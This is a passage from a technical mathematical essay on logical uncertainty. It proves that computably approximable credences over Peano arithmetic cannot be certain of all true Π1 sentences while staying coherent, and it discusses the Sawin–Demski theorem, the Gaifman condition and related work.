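Jeroslow's theorem also covers a coherent P with intermediate values when combined with Mercier and colleagues' construction, which turns a computable P into a completion. The construction chooses between a sentence and its negation using estimates of P with a guaranteed margin of error, so a program that approximates P without such a guarantee is not enough.

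Suppose, though, that the construction could find out whether any given computation ever stops. It could then check whether any later estimate of P(φ) differs from the present one by more than a hundredth, since a search for such an estimate is a computation that stops only if it finds one. If there is one, the construction moves on to a later estimate and checks again. Because the estimates converge, the check eventually finds no such difference, and the estimate it has reached is within a hundredth of P(φ). The same method works for any margin.

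An ordinary program can imitate this improved construction by trial and error. It treats each computation in question as running forever, and corrects this if the computation stops. Each decision in the construction depends on finitely many answers, so the program's version of it eventually stops changing. The program thus approximates a completion in which any finite set of sentences has positive joint probability under P. By Jeroslow's theorem, this completion omits some true Π1 sentence φ, so it contains the negation of φ. The negation therefore has positive probability, and P(φ) is below 1.

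This proves what Garrabrant and colleagues state about their desiderata. But it doesn't show how far below 1 the credence must be, and it uses the laws of probability throughout. A more direct argument, which uses Rosser's method for strengthening Gödel's theorem, gives a specific number and assumes less than coherence.

### A sentence about the reasoner's own credence in it

The direct argument makes four assumptions:

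- One program outputs P_n(φ) for every n and φ, and these numbers converge to P(φ).
- P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.
- If P(φ) = 1 and PA proves that φ implies ψ, then P(ψ) = 1.
- If P(not φ) = 1, then P(φ) = 0.

Only the third and fourth concern coherence, and they apply only to sentences that the reasoner ends up certain of, so P need not obey the addition law or any other law about intermediate probabilities.

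Rosser's sentence of 1936 compares two searches. It amounts to the claim that for every proof of it there is a proof of its negation that is at least as short. Salehi and Seraji write out such a sentence in full for theories that contain true Πn sentences among their resources. For probabilities, the comparison is between two ways in which a credence can settle down. Use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to this:

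Let D be the sentence "there is an m such that P_n(D) ≤ 2/3 for all n ≥ m, and such that no m′ < m has P_n(D) ≥ 1/3 for all n ≥ m′".

Let Low(m) stand for "P_n(D) ≤ 2/3 for all n ≥ m", and High(m) for "P_n(D) ≥ 1/3 for all n ≥ m". For each m, both are Π1 sentences, because each instance can be checked by running the program to stage n. D is true exactly when the credence in D settles at or below 2/3, and does so no later than it settles at or above 1/3. The table gives the truth value of D for four ways the credence might develop.

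| Credence in D, from stage 0 on | First m for which Low(m) is true | First m for which High(m) is true | D is | The assumptions require P(D) to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | true | 1 |
| falls from 0.5 towards 0 | 0 | none | true | 1 |
| 0.9 for ten stages, then always 0.5 | 10 | 0 | false | 0 |
| rises from 0.5 towards 1 | none | 0 | false | 0 |

None of the four reasoners has the limiting credence that its own assumptions require. The proof that no reasoner does has two cases.

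**D is true.**

1. For some m, Low(m) is true and High(0), High(1) and so on up to High(m − 1) are all false.
2. Each of these false sentences fails at a particular stage, where the credence in D is below 1/3. PA can confirm this by reproducing the program's calculation, so PA refutes all m of them.
3. PA therefore proves that Low(m) implies D.
4. Low(m) is a true Π1 sentence, so P(Low(m)) = 1 and hence P(D) = 1.
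5. But since Low(m) is true, the credence in D never exceeds 2/3 from stage m on, and its limit is at most 2/3. This contradicts step 4.

**D is false.**

1. The credence in D converges, and any number is either below 2/3 or above 1/3. So Low(m) is true for some m, or High(m) is true for some m.
2. In fact High(k) is true for some k. If Low(m) is true for some m, then D can be false only because High(k) is true for some k below m. If Low(m) is true for no m, step 1 supplies a k directly.
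3. Take the smallest k for which High(k) is true. Low(k) must be false, since otherwise k would be a number of the kind that D claims to exist. So at some stage n ≥ k the credence in D is above 2/3, and PA can confirm this by calculation.
4. PA can now prove that High(k) implies the negation of D. No m up to k satisfies Low(m), because of the credence at stage n. No m above k will do either, because k is below it and High(k) holds.
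5. High(k) is a true Π1 sentence, so P(High(k)) = 1. It follows that P(not D) = 1 and P(D) = 0.
6. But since High(k) is true, the credence in D never falls below 1/3 from stage k on, and its limit is at least 1/3. This contradicts step 5.

Both cases are impossible, so no program meets all four assumptions. The proof needs convergence only at the start of the second case, because a credence that swung between 0 and 1 forever would satisfy neither Low(m) nor High(m) for any m.

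In the case of L, a credence could escape by hovering around one half and crossing it infinitely often. The two overlapping thresholds close this escape, because such a credence eventually stays both below 2/3 and above 1/3. Because a credence can settle in both ways, D needs its second clause, about what happened first, to decide between them. A true Π1 sentence and a finite calculation are enough to establish the outcome in every case.

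For a coherent P, the proof also gives an upper bound of 2/3. If D is true, Low(m) implies D, so P(Low(m)) ≤ P(D) ≤ 2/3. If D is false, High(k) implies the negation of D, so P(High(k)) ≤ 1 − P(D) ≤ 2/3. Either way, there is a true Π1 sentence about the reasoner's own credences that the reasoner can confirm at any number of stages without its credence in that sentence ever approaching a value above 2/3.

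Thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51 would lower this bound to 0.51. A single application of the method cannot lower it below one half, because the bound is the larger of P(D) and P(not D) that the thresholds permit, and a reasoner can assign one half to each.

### Some true generalisations get credences close to 0

Repeating the argument removes that limit. If P is coherent and a program approximates it, then for every positive number ε, some true Π1 sentence has a limiting credence below ε.

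Let φ₁ be the true Π1 sentence just found, with P(φ₁) ≤ 2/3. If P(φ₁) = 0, the claim already holds. Otherwise, condition on φ₁, and let

Q_n(ψ) = P_n(ψ and φ₁) / P_n(φ₁).

A program can compute this ratio, counting it as 0 at any stage where the denominator is 0. There are only finitely many such stages, because the denominator converges to a positive number. The ratio converges to Q(ψ) = P(ψ given φ₁), and Q is coherent: it is what remains of the distribution over completions once those without φ₁ are removed. The sentence D, rewritten with Q_n in place of P_n, now yields a true Π1 sentence φ₂ with Q(φ₂) ≤ 2/3. Therefore

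P(φ₁ and φ₂) = P(φ₁) × P(φ₂ given φ₁) ≤ 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

The conjunction of two Π1 sentences is equivalent to a single Π1 sentence, since "every x has R(x), and every x has S(x)" means the same as "every x has both". One can therefore condition on the conjunction and repeat the step. After k rounds there is a true Π1 sentence with limiting credence at most (2/3)^k, which is below 1% after 12 rounds and below one in a million after 35. A coherent reasoner that a program approximates therefore ends up rejecting some true generalisations with near certainty.

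The probability that a completion drawn from P contains every true Π1 sentence is at most (2/3)^k for every k, so it is 0. With probability 1, then, the completion falsely claims that some true generalisation has a counterexample, which makes it ω-inconsistent. No program can approximate a distribution that gives the set of true sentences any positive probability, even one in a billion.

Random choices do not help either. A program that imitates Demski's process by trial and error, and can revise its verdicts, arrives with probability 1 at an ω-inconsistent completion of PA. A program that cannot revise its verdicts does worse. According to *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), work by Levin and Stephan shows implicitly that the completions of PA form a "deep" class. Roughly, this means that if such a program makes random choices, its chance of matching some completion over a long initial stretch falls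 towards 0 at a computable rate.

How much this matters depends on which sentences get the low credences. The sentences in the proof are about the reasoner itself and contain a description of its program. The proof doesn't show that the reasoner would have low credence in Goldbach's conjecture or any other generalisation that mathematicians have studied. By Hahn's lower bound of 2^(−length), a true generalisation whose probability under Demski's prior is below one in a million must be at least 20 units long.

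The troublesome sentences Low(m) are about numbers, so they can't be set aside as being about something else. Each describes the output of a computation, like the claim that a certain program never prints a 7, and in the language of PA it is about addition and multiplication in the same sense as Goldbach's conjecture. Logical inductors, the reasoners that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, are coherent in the limit and computably approximable, so they too have limiting credences arbitrarily close to 0 in some true Π1 sentences. They are also non-dogmatic, so none of these credences is exactly 0.

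More computing power moves the conflict to a higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Salehi and Seraji show that a completion of PA can contain all the true Π1 sentences and still be definable in arithmetic, with a definition one level more complex than that of anything a program can approximate. A reasoner that could tell whether any given computation halts could approximate such a completion, and so be coherent and certain of every true Π1 sentence. By Hájek's generalisation of Jeroslow's theorem, however, the completion must omit some true Π2 sentence.

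## What does the Sawin–Demski theorem add?

A coherent reasoner that a program approximates cannot become certain of every true Π1 sentence. Requiring less coherence makes this certainty possible again. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that if a program approximates a reasoner that becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence and satisfies even a very weak form of coherence, the reasoner gives limiting credence 0 to some true Π2 sentence.

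### From a workshop to three statements of the theorem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, held a workshop in Berkeley from 8 to 14 July 2013. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the eight participants worked partly on Demski's random process for building theories, and the theorem was the main result of the week. Demski had proposed adding a version of the Gaifman condition to his prior so that it would learn generalisations, but Sawin showed that this had bad consequences.

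Two days after the workshop, Demski reported the result on a mailing list, in Laurent's thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013) about the distribution of Hutter and colleagues. He wrote that even "much-restricted versions" of the Gaifman condition cause problems. In August he explained that he and Sawin had shared their draft with only a few people, partly because they were unsure whether the result was new. MIRI released the report in December 2014 under the title *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*.

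Published accounts state the theorem differently. In their abstract, Sawin and Demski claim that certainty about true Π1 sentences, together with "some plausible coherence properties", forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 statements. In MIRI's account of the workshop, the limiting probabilities are exactly zero, as they are in Demski's 2013 statement, which is for logically coherent distributions. Garrabrant and colleagues present the theorem as an incompatibility between computable approximability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and a very weak form of coherence in the limit.

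A reasoner could give true sentences arbitrarily low credences without giving any of them exactly 0. For example, it could give one true sentence a credence of one in a thousand, another one in a million, and so on without end. Such a reasoner would still be non-dogmatic, so the clash that Garrabrant and colleagues describe requires the stronger version, in which some true sentence gets a credence of 0.

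It also requires the weak form of non-dogmatism, because the strict form, though closer to the wording of Garrabrant and colleagues, conflicts with inductivity even if the probabilities don't have to be computable.

### A true sentence with limiting credence 0

The following proof is a reconstruction and may differ from Sawin and Demski's. It assumes that a program outputs the credences P_n(φ), that they converge to P(φ), and that P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ. Its only coherence assumption, called the *exclusion rule* here, is that if P(φ) = 1 and PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(ψ) = 0.

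By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to this:

G: "for every k ≥ 1, P_n(G) is below 1/k for infinitely many n".

G is the claim that the reasoner's credence in G keeps coming arbitrarily close to 0. It is a Π2 sentence because it has the form "for every k and m there is an n ≥ m such that P_n(G) is below 1/k", and we can check whether P_n(G) is below 1/k by running the program to stage n.

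1. Suppose that G is false. Then for some k and m, the credence in G is at least 1/k at every stage from m on. Call this statement S.
2. S is a Π1 sentence, because each of its instances can be checked by running the program. Since it is true, P(S) = 1.
3. PA proves that S and G are not both true, so P(G) = 0 by the exclusion rule.
4. But S puts the credence in G at 1/k or more from stage m on, so P(G) is at least 1/k. This contradicts step 3.
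5. G is therefore true. The credence in G falls below every 1/k infinitely often, and since it converges, its limit is 0.

Unlike the usual self-referential sentences, G has a truth value that is never in doubt. The proof shows that G is true, and G describes exactly the mistake that the reasoner makes about it.

The theorem also confirms that no program can approximate the distribution of Hutter and colleagues, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the same report. Once conditioned on Peano's axioms, that distribution assigns probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence, as Hutter wrote in Laurent's thread, so it never assigns probability 0 to a true Π2 sentence.

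### The version with a fixed threshold

A simpler sentence matches the abstract's wording. For any positive ε, such as one in a million, let G_ε be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "P_n(G_ε) is below ε for infinitely many n". If G_ε were false, the credence in it would stay at ε or more from some stage on. The statement that it does so would be a true Π1 sentence incompatible with G_ε, so the credence in G_ε would have to converge to 0, which contradicts its staying at ε or more. So G_ε is true and its limiting credence is at most ε.

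G_ε consists of a description of the reasoner's program, a definition of ε and a little logical notation. As ε shrinks, only its definition changes, and it grows very slowly, since 2^(−1,000,000) takes hardly more symbols to define than 2^(−1,000). G_ε can therefore be short relative to how improbable the reasoner finds it. Under Demski's prior, by contrast, a true sentence of length 10,000 has a probability of at least 2^(−10,000). If the program's description takes up most of that length, a reasoner covered by the theorem gives some true sentence of about the same length a credence below 2^(−1,000,000). G_ε still contains the program's description, though, so a reasoner with a long program has a long G_ε.

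The threshold version also applies to reasoners that fall slightly short of certainty. Suppose the limiting credence in every true Π1 sentence is at least 99%, and the limiting credences of two incompatible sentences never add up to more than 100%. Take ε = 2%. If G_ε were false, it would be incompatible with a true Π1 sentence whose limiting credence is at least 99%, so its own limiting credence would be at most 1%. But its credence would also stay at 2% or more, which is a contradiction. So G_ε is true, and the reasoner gives it a limiting credence of at most 2%.

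### How much coherence each proof uses

The proof with the sentence D rules out coherent reasoners altogether. If D is false, the proof also uses the exclusion rule. If D is true, it needs a second rule, here called the *consequence rule*: if P(φ) = 1 and PA proves that φ implies ψ, then P(ψ) = 1.

| | Proof with D | Proof with G |
|---|---|---|
| A program outputs credences that converge | assumed | assumed |
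| Every true Π1 sentence has limiting credence 1 | assumed | assumed |
| Exclusion rule | assumed | assumed |
| Consequence rule | assumed | not needed |
| Conclusion | no such reasoner exists | a true Π2 sentence has limiting credence 0 |

A coherent reasoner obeys both rules, so no coherent and approximable distribution is certain of the true Π1 sentences. Demski's 2013 statement that every such distribution gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence is therefore vacuously true. The theorem has content only for reasoners that obey the exclusion rule but sometimes break the consequence rule. This fits Garrabrant and colleagues' phrase "a very weak form" of coherence.

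Reasoners of this kind exist. A simple one gives each Π1 sentence credence 1 until it finds a counterexample, and 0 after that. For any other sentence φ, it uses a numbered list of derivations, each from the axioms of PA and one Π1 premise. At stage n, it searches the first n derivations for the earliest one that ends in φ and whose premise has no counterexample below n. If that is number j on the list, it gives φ credence 1/(j + 1), and if there is none, it gives φ credence 0.

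These credences converge. If φ follows from PA and some true Π1 sentence, the reasoner eventually discards every earlier derivation with a false premise and settles on a positive value. If there is no such Π1 sentence, the reasoner eventually discards each derivation of φ, and the credence tends to 0. Only truths get a positive limiting credence, so the exclusion rule holds. The consequence rule fails, because the reasoner may be certain of a Π1 sentence but give one of its consequences a credence of one in a thousand.

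By the theorem, this reasoner must give credence 0 to a true Π2 sentence. Its credence in G does tend to 0, but so does its credence in the negation of G, which is false. A coherent reasoner with credence 0 in G would have to believe the negation, whereas this one has no real opinion on whether G is true.

### Why certainty about Π1 sentences looked attractive

Demski's first reason for wanting this certainty was that consistency statements are Π1 sentences, so the reasoner could come to accept more than its axioms prove. He imagined an AI that started from some axioms, came to recognise that they were consistent, and so gained logical strength. He saw this as a step towards an AI that could trust itself.

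He also anticipated the objection that the reasoner might trust every consistent axiom system and still be unable to trust itself. The reasoner is a program whose credences converge, not a system of axioms, and statements about convergence are higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than consistency statements.

Demski's answer was the self-knowledge that comes with certainty about Σ2 sentences. A reasoner with that certainty uses a true Π1 sentence about its later credences in S to infer where its credence in S will settle. He compared this with the probabilistic reflection principle from an earlier MIRI workshop. Under that principle, a reasoner whose probability for S lies strictly between two bounds is certain that it lies between them.

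But this answer uses the consequence rule to get from the Π1 sentence to the claim about where the credence will settle. That claim is a Σ2 sentence. D is also equivalent to a Σ2 sentence and, when true, follows from a true Π1 sentence in the same way. No computable, convergent reasoner can always take this step and also obey the exclusion rule, because that would lead to the contradiction about D. The remaining reasoners are still certain about consistency, which requires no inference, but they are not guaranteed to know their own credences.

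The forum post *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes another approach to self-knowledge. It seeks a coherent distribution that is definable by a formula of arithmetic and assigns probability 1 to certain true statements about its own probabilities. To find one, it uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a mapping from points to sets has a point that belongs to the set it is mapped to. Here the points are distributions, and a fixed point is a distribution that is accurate about its own probabilities.

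The argument about D does not rule out a coherent distribution of this kind, because the distribution can assign probability 1 to the claim that the credence in D will eventually stay below 2/3 without assigning probability 1 to "P_n(D) is at most 2/3 for all n ≥ m" for any particular m. The truth of D depends on which m comes first. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues also learn to assign accurate probabilities to statements about their current credences, without assigning probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. So Demski could have had much of the self-knowledge he wanted without the condition he hoped would provide it.

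### How serious is the failure?

Demski thought it severe. The reason for using probabilities in mathematics is to allow what he called soft failure, in which a reasoner without full knowledge can still give reasonable credences. A limiting credence of 0 in a truth is a hard failure, and more thinking doesn't help, because the credence in G tends to 0 as the reasoner thinks longer.

He also thought that some of these failures were tolerable, because any reasoner with beliefs about its own probabilities must be ignorant or mistaken about some of them. One example involves a sentence L that is equivalent to the claim that the credence in L eventually stays at or below one half. A reasoner with the correct limiting credence in L would face a contradiction. The reflection principle avoids this because it covers only probabilities strictly between two bounds, so a reasoner whose probability is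 exactly one half may be unsure which side of one half it is on.

G depends on a boundary of the same kind. Suppose that a reasoner wrongly believes that its credence in S settles between 0.6 and 0.7, when it settles at 0.8. Then "the credence stays above 0.75" is a true Π1 sentence, and by the exclusion rule the false belief gets 0. This correction fails only when the limit of the credence falls exactly on a boundary. The negation of G is the claim that the credence in G stays above some positive number, and the true limit is 0, the boundary of the positive numbers. An error of this sort need not affect anyone who wants to know about primes. G has little practical interest, and Hutter, replying to Demski in Laurent's thread, insisted on the Gaifman condition only "for hypotheses of practical interest".

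Demski added, however, that there could be many more errors than these. The proof itself yields one. Let A be the sentence "whenever a true Π1 sentence excludes ψ, the credence in ψ converges to 0". A expresses the virtue that the proof relies on, and it is true of every reasoner the theorem covers. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing else about the reasoner, and PA can carry them out, so PA proves that A implies G. Suppose that the reasoner, like the simple one described above, never gives a positive limiting credence to one sentence and 0 to another that PA derives from it. Since P(G) = 0, P(A) must then be 0 as well.

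Such a reasoner has the virtue but ends up treating it as impossible that it does. A consistent theory that cannot prove its own consistency has a milder problem, because it leaves the question open. The reasoner's error about A is a real problem for anyone who wanted to base self-trust on Π1 certainty. It is harder to dismiss than the error about G, because A is a general statement about how the program works and doesn't mention its own probability.

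Demski also used the theorem to test other proposals for assigning probabilities to sentences. In an online discussion of one, the proposer guessed that an unprovable generalisation would get probability 1 if each of its instances was provable. Demski replied that any convergent distribution with this property would also converge to 0 on some true sentences. The property, which had looked like a merit, was therefore a reason to worry about the proposal. Demski thought the best response might be to weaken coherence further.

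### Was the result already known?

Commenters on a web forum discussed whether the theorem was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in Gaifman and Snir's 1982 paper. Alex Mennen had looked at the paper and thought the theorem probably was not. Another commenter, who had read part of the paper, agreed but would not have been surprised if another theorem in it were relevant. One reason given for doubting any connection was that Sawin's theorem is about computable distributions, whereas Gaifman and Snir's distributions cannot even be defined in arithmetic.

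The definitions in the paper support this, because all of Gaifman and Snir's probabilities assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, which rules out the mistake about G. The paper calls some probabilities "recursive", but this means only that their values are computable for simple combinations of empirical facts, such as the results of particular coin tosses.

The theorem is therefore not directly a special case, but a translation might connect it to Gaifman and Snir's work. One could treat "sentence number v is true" as an empirical predicate, like "toss v lands heads". A coherent distribution over completions of PA then becomes one of Gaifman and Snir's probabilities, and their results on how complex a probability must be to avoid dogmatism apply to it. None of the commenters tried this, and it would not cover the incoherent reasoners for which Sawin and Demski's theorem is nontrivial.

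Jeroslow's 1975 theorem is a closer predecessor, but Jeroslow assumed that the accepted sentences are closed under deduction, which amounts to the consequence rule. His theorem therefore doesn't apply to a reasoner that is certain of some sentences but less than certain of their consequences, whereas the proof with G does.

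## Which assumptions do the proofs need?

The proof with the sentence D shows that no program can have credences that converge, become certain of every true Π1 sentence, and obey both the consequence rule and the exclusion rule. The consequence rule covers what follows from a certainty, and the exclusion rule covers what a certainty rules out. The proof needs all of these assumptions, because for each one there is a reasoner that violates only that one.

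| Assumption dropped | A reasoner that satisfies the others |
|---|---|
| The credences converge | one that revises a list of verdicts forever |
| A program outputs the credences | one that gives every truth 1 and every falsehood 0 |
| Every true Π1 sentence has limiting credence 1 | Demski's prior |
| Consequence rule | one that gives a sentence less credence the later its first surviving derivation comes |
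| Exclusion rule | one that gives a sentence 1 until PA refutes it, and 0 after that |
| The language can describe programs | one that decides arithmetic with addition alone |

### Credences that never settle

If credences need not converge, we can still call a reasoner certain of φ when P_n(φ) approaches 1, and say that it rejects φ when P_n(φ) approaches 0. The proof that uses D then fails if the credence in D falls below 1/3 and rises above 2/3 infinitely often. In that case D is false because for every m there is some n ≥ m with P_n(D) above 2/3. This is a Π2 fact, and a reasoner that is certain only of the true Π1 sentences and their consequences need not be certain of it.

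A program that never has to settle can obey far more of the probability laws than the proof uses. At stage n, it tries to mark the first j sentences on a list of all sentences as true or false, subject to two conditions:

- It must mark a Π1 sentence true if no number below n is a counterexample.
- None of the first n derivations in PA may refute the marking or any initial part of it.

The program takes the largest j up to n for which it finds such a marking. It gives credence 1 to the sentences marked true and 0 to all others.

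For any fixed number of sentences, the correct marking meets both conditions once n exceeds the smallest counterexample to each false Π1 sentence among them. So j grows without bound, and every true Π1 sentence eventually has credence 1 permanently. Every marking that contradicts PA eventually fails, so each individual law of probability also holds from some stage on. For example, if PA proves that φ implies ψ, the credence in ψ is eventually always at least the credence in φ. But the credence in sentences such as D switches between 0 and 1 forever.

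If a reasoner escapes the proof by letting its credences oscillate, they must swing widely on some sentences. With thresholds of 1% and 99% instead of 1/3 and 2/3, the same argument yields a sentence on which the credence keeps falling below 1% and rising above 99%.

The argument that G is true does not assume convergence, so without that assumption the credence in G still comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If a reasoner's credences do not converge, its credence in G may rise again each time, but nothing guarantees that it will.

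A convergent reasoner eventually stays close to its final opinion, although nobody can tell when it has reached that point. A reasoner whose probability for D oscillates forever has no final opinion. In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski describes the non-convergence of reasoners that update on logical statements as "about as bad as could be".

### Arithmetic without multiplication

D and G both refer to the values of P_n, so the language must be able to describe the run of a program. Addition and multiplication together are enough for this, because Gödel showed how to use them to encode a sequence of numbers of any length, and such a sequence can record the successive states of a computation.

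The proofs need more than addition. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that a program can decide the truth of every sentence about the natural numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. The method removes quantifiers one at a time. For example, it replaces "some y has y + y = x" with "x is divisible by 2". The sentence "for every x, some y has x = y + y or x = y + y + 1" then becomes a claim about remainders on division by 2, so the program only has to check 0 and 1.

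In this language, a program can meet all the criteria by giving every truth probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. These probabilities satisfy the full Gaifman condition, and they are strictly non-dogmatic because Presburger's axioms prove every truth of the language. The program also computes P outright. The criteria for the limit therefore no longer conflict, but a reasoner with limited time would still be uncertain about many sentences, because Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision procedure takes doubly exponential time on some of them. The language also cannot define the prime numbers, so it cannot express Goldbach's conjecture.

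Weakening the axioms while keeping multiplication does not remove the incompatibility. The proofs use PA to check finite calculations and to compare numbers with a given number such as 12, but they never use induction. Robinson arithmetic, which has a handful of axioms and no induction, is strong enough for both proofs, as it is for Rosser's theorem.

One could also keep both operations and limit how often the quantifiers in a sentence may alternate. Mercier and colleagues point out that arithmetic can define truth, and therefore a prior, for the sentences below any fixed limit. But they find that a program can compute such a prior only if every quantifier is bounded, as in "for every x below 1,000", a restriction they call "draconian". If approximation is enough, the language can also include Π1 sentences, since a program can give each one credence 1 until it finds a counterexample.

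### Reasoners with an oracle

An oracle for the halting problem is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. A reasoner with this oracle can check whether a Π1 sentence is true by asking whether a search for a counterexample stops. It can then add all the true Π1 sentences to PA as axioms and run Demski's random process on the extended theory. It still has to search for contradictions without knowing how long to search, so it revises its estimates as an ordinary program does.

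The resulting P is coherent and assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. Like Demski's original prior, it gives every true sentence a positive probability. P therefore satisfies coherence, Gaifman inductivity and weak non-dogmatism together.

The freedom to revise matters as much as the oracle. A program with the oracle can compute the same probabilities that an ordinary program can approximate by revising its estimates, and Mercier and colleagues use this equivalence to show that conditional probabilities can be approximated too. An oracle reasoner that had to state each probability with a guaranteed margin of error could therefore do no more than an ordinary program that may revise, and the original impossibility proof would apply to it.

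The proof with D does not apply to an oracle reasoner that may revise its credences. A sentence about those credences must also describe the oracle's answers, and an answer such as "this program never stops" is already a Π1 sentence. The sentence "P_n(D) ≤ 2/3 for all n ≥ m" is therefore a Π2 sentence, so a reasoner that is certain of every true Π1 sentence need not be certain of it.

If we also require certainty about every true Π2 sentence, the contradiction returns. PA can no longer confirm the credence at each stage by calculation, but we can include the facts about these credences in the Π2 sentence from which the reasoner infers D or its negation. Under the exclusion rule alone, the corresponding version of G is a true Π3 sentence with limiting credence 0. A stronger oracle, for programs that already have access to the first one, moves both results up another level, as does each further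 oracle built this way.

### How little coherence the proofs use

In each case of the two proofs, the reasoner takes one step of implication or exclusion, from a single Π1 sentence about its later credences to D or G. PA's derivation of that step may be long, because in the proof with D it includes calculating credences at many stages, but the reasoner only has to respect the result.

In particular, neither proof requires the reasoner to combine two beliefs. Both still apply to a reasoner that is sure of φ and of ψ but not of "φ and ψ", just as someone may be sure of each statement in a book but doubt that all of them are true.

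The proof with D needs both the consequence rule and the exclusion rule. A reasoner that gives each sentence credence 1 until PA refutes it is certain of every true Π1 sentence, since PA refutes no truth. It also obeys the consequence rule, because if PA refuted a consequence of φ it would refute φ too. But it violates the exclusion rule, because it ends up certain of both Con(PA) and its negation. The reasoner that ranks derivations violates the consequence rule instead, but unlike the first, it never gives a falsehood a positive limiting credence.

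### Additivity and nonstandard numbers

Neither proof uses any form of additivity, but the full Gaifman condition closely resembles countable additivity. *Countable additivity* is the law that if the events in an infinite sequence do not overlap, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. For a finitely additive probability, this is equivalent to requiring that if each event in a sequence contains the next, their probabilities approach the probability that all of them occur.

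The conjunctions "ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)" describe such a sequence, and the full Gaifman condition requires their probabilities to approach P(for every x, ψ(x)). However, an ω-inconsistent completion of PA can contain every instance without the generalisation. What countable additivity over completions actually gives is

lim P(ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)) = P(for every x, ψ(x)) + q,

where q is the probability of drawing a completion that contains every instance but also contains "some x lacks ψ". The full Gaifman condition requires q to be 0 for every ψ. For example, if P divides its weight equally between the set of true sentences and a completion that contains the negation of Con(PA), the limit for Con(PA) is 1, but P(Con(PA)) = ½. The other half is q.

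The models of such a completion contain *nonstandard numbers*, which are larger than every one of 0, 1, 2, .... We can show that models with such numbers exist by using the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets has one. Suppose we add to PA a new name c and the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of these axioms if c names a large enough number, so some model satisfies them all, and c is nonstandard in that model. In a model where Con(PA) is false, the number that supposedly encodes a proof of 0 = 1 is nonstandard.

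Hutter and colleagues use the compactness theorem to show that every coherent P is automatically countably additive over models. Countable additivity could fail only if there were a sequence of sentences, each implying the one before, that had no model in common but whose probabilities stayed above some positive number. By compactness, if the sentences have no model in common, one of them is already contradictory, so it and all later ones have probability 0. They also prove that P satisfies the full Gaifman condition exactly when it gives probability 0 to the set of models they call non-separating. In arithmetic, these are the models in which some element has an expressible property that none of 0, 1, 2 and so on has.

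A coherent P can therefore be additive and still violate the Gaifman condition about as badly as possible. If a program approximates P, some true Π1 sentence has probability below one in a million, even though each of its instances has probability 1.

Requiring a coherent P to be accurate about its own probabilities can also force it away from the standard numbers. The forum post *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* studies such "reflective" distributions. It defines a standard theory as a complete theory that contains all the truths of arithmetic and whose symbol for probability describes an actual function with values between 0 and 1. Its main theorem is that every coherent, reflective distribution gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories.

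Gaifman and Snir exclude nonstandard numbers by considering only worlds whose objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on. In these worlds, "for every x, ψ(x)" is true exactly when all its instances are, so the full Gaifman condition follows from countable additivity. Mercier and colleagues are right that finite additivity is enough for pure arithmetic, where only one world remains and every truth has probability 1, but their claim fails once the language contains an empirical predicate.

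Suppose exactly one toss in an infinite sequence lands heads, and a fair lottery over the natural numbers determines which one. For every n, the probability that one of the first n tosses lands heads is 0. But the probability that some toss lands heads is 1, which violates the full Gaifman condition. The proof by Mercier and colleagues relies on a theorem of Gaifman and Snir that already assumes this condition.

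### Computable credences and countable additivity

A fair lottery over the natural numbers is finitely additive but not countably additive. If every number had the same positive probability, the probabilities would sum to infinity, and if every number had probability 0, they would sum to 0 instead of 1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought a reasoner should be free to regard such a lottery as fair, so he rejected countable additivity as a requirement.

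Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that no computable agent can have credences of this kind. The paper's main theorem states that any computable probability measure on a countably generated algebra (one that can be built from countably many basic events) is countably additive. Lopez-Wild concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for agents with limited powers, because they could not have credences that are only finitely additive.

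The argument depends on how the machine receives its input. It reads an infinite description of an event piece by piece and writes down ever closer estimates of the event's probability, which it may never retract. Suppose the lottery gives the even numbers probability ½ and the machine is reading a description of that set. After finitely many pieces, it must write down an estimate within 0.2 of the correct value. But those pieces could also begin the description of a finite set, such as the even numbers up to 1,000, which has probability 0, and no estimate is within 0.2 of both ½ and 0.

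This reasoning works for the algebra of all sets of natural numbers, but the theorem as stated is too general. A counterexample uses only the finite sets, which get probability 0, and the sets that leave out finitely many numbers, which get probability 1. This measure is finitely but not countably additive, yet a program can easily compute it because each of these sets has a finite description that shows which kind it is.

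The setting also differs from that of credences in arithmetic in three ways:

- A sentence is finite, so a program can read all of it before giving a credence.
- Computable approximability allows a program to revise its credences forever, without a margin of error.
- Countable additivity over completions comes free with coherence, so a coherent P that violates the Gaifman condition is not an example of the kind of measure that Lopez-Wild wants to exclude.

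The theorem does not settle the conflict between the criteria, as Demski's prior shows. This prior is countably additive over completions and a program can approximate it, but it violates the full Gaifman condition.

Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* uses a setting closer to arithmetic, in which the basic events are named by whole numbers. An algorithm recovers an agent's probabilities from its judgements about which of two events is more likely. The paper assumes countable additivity rather than proving it. Its definition of a computable measure still requires a guaranteed margin of error, which no program can provide for a coherent P over PA.

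## Do the criteria also conflict when the reasoner updates on proofs?

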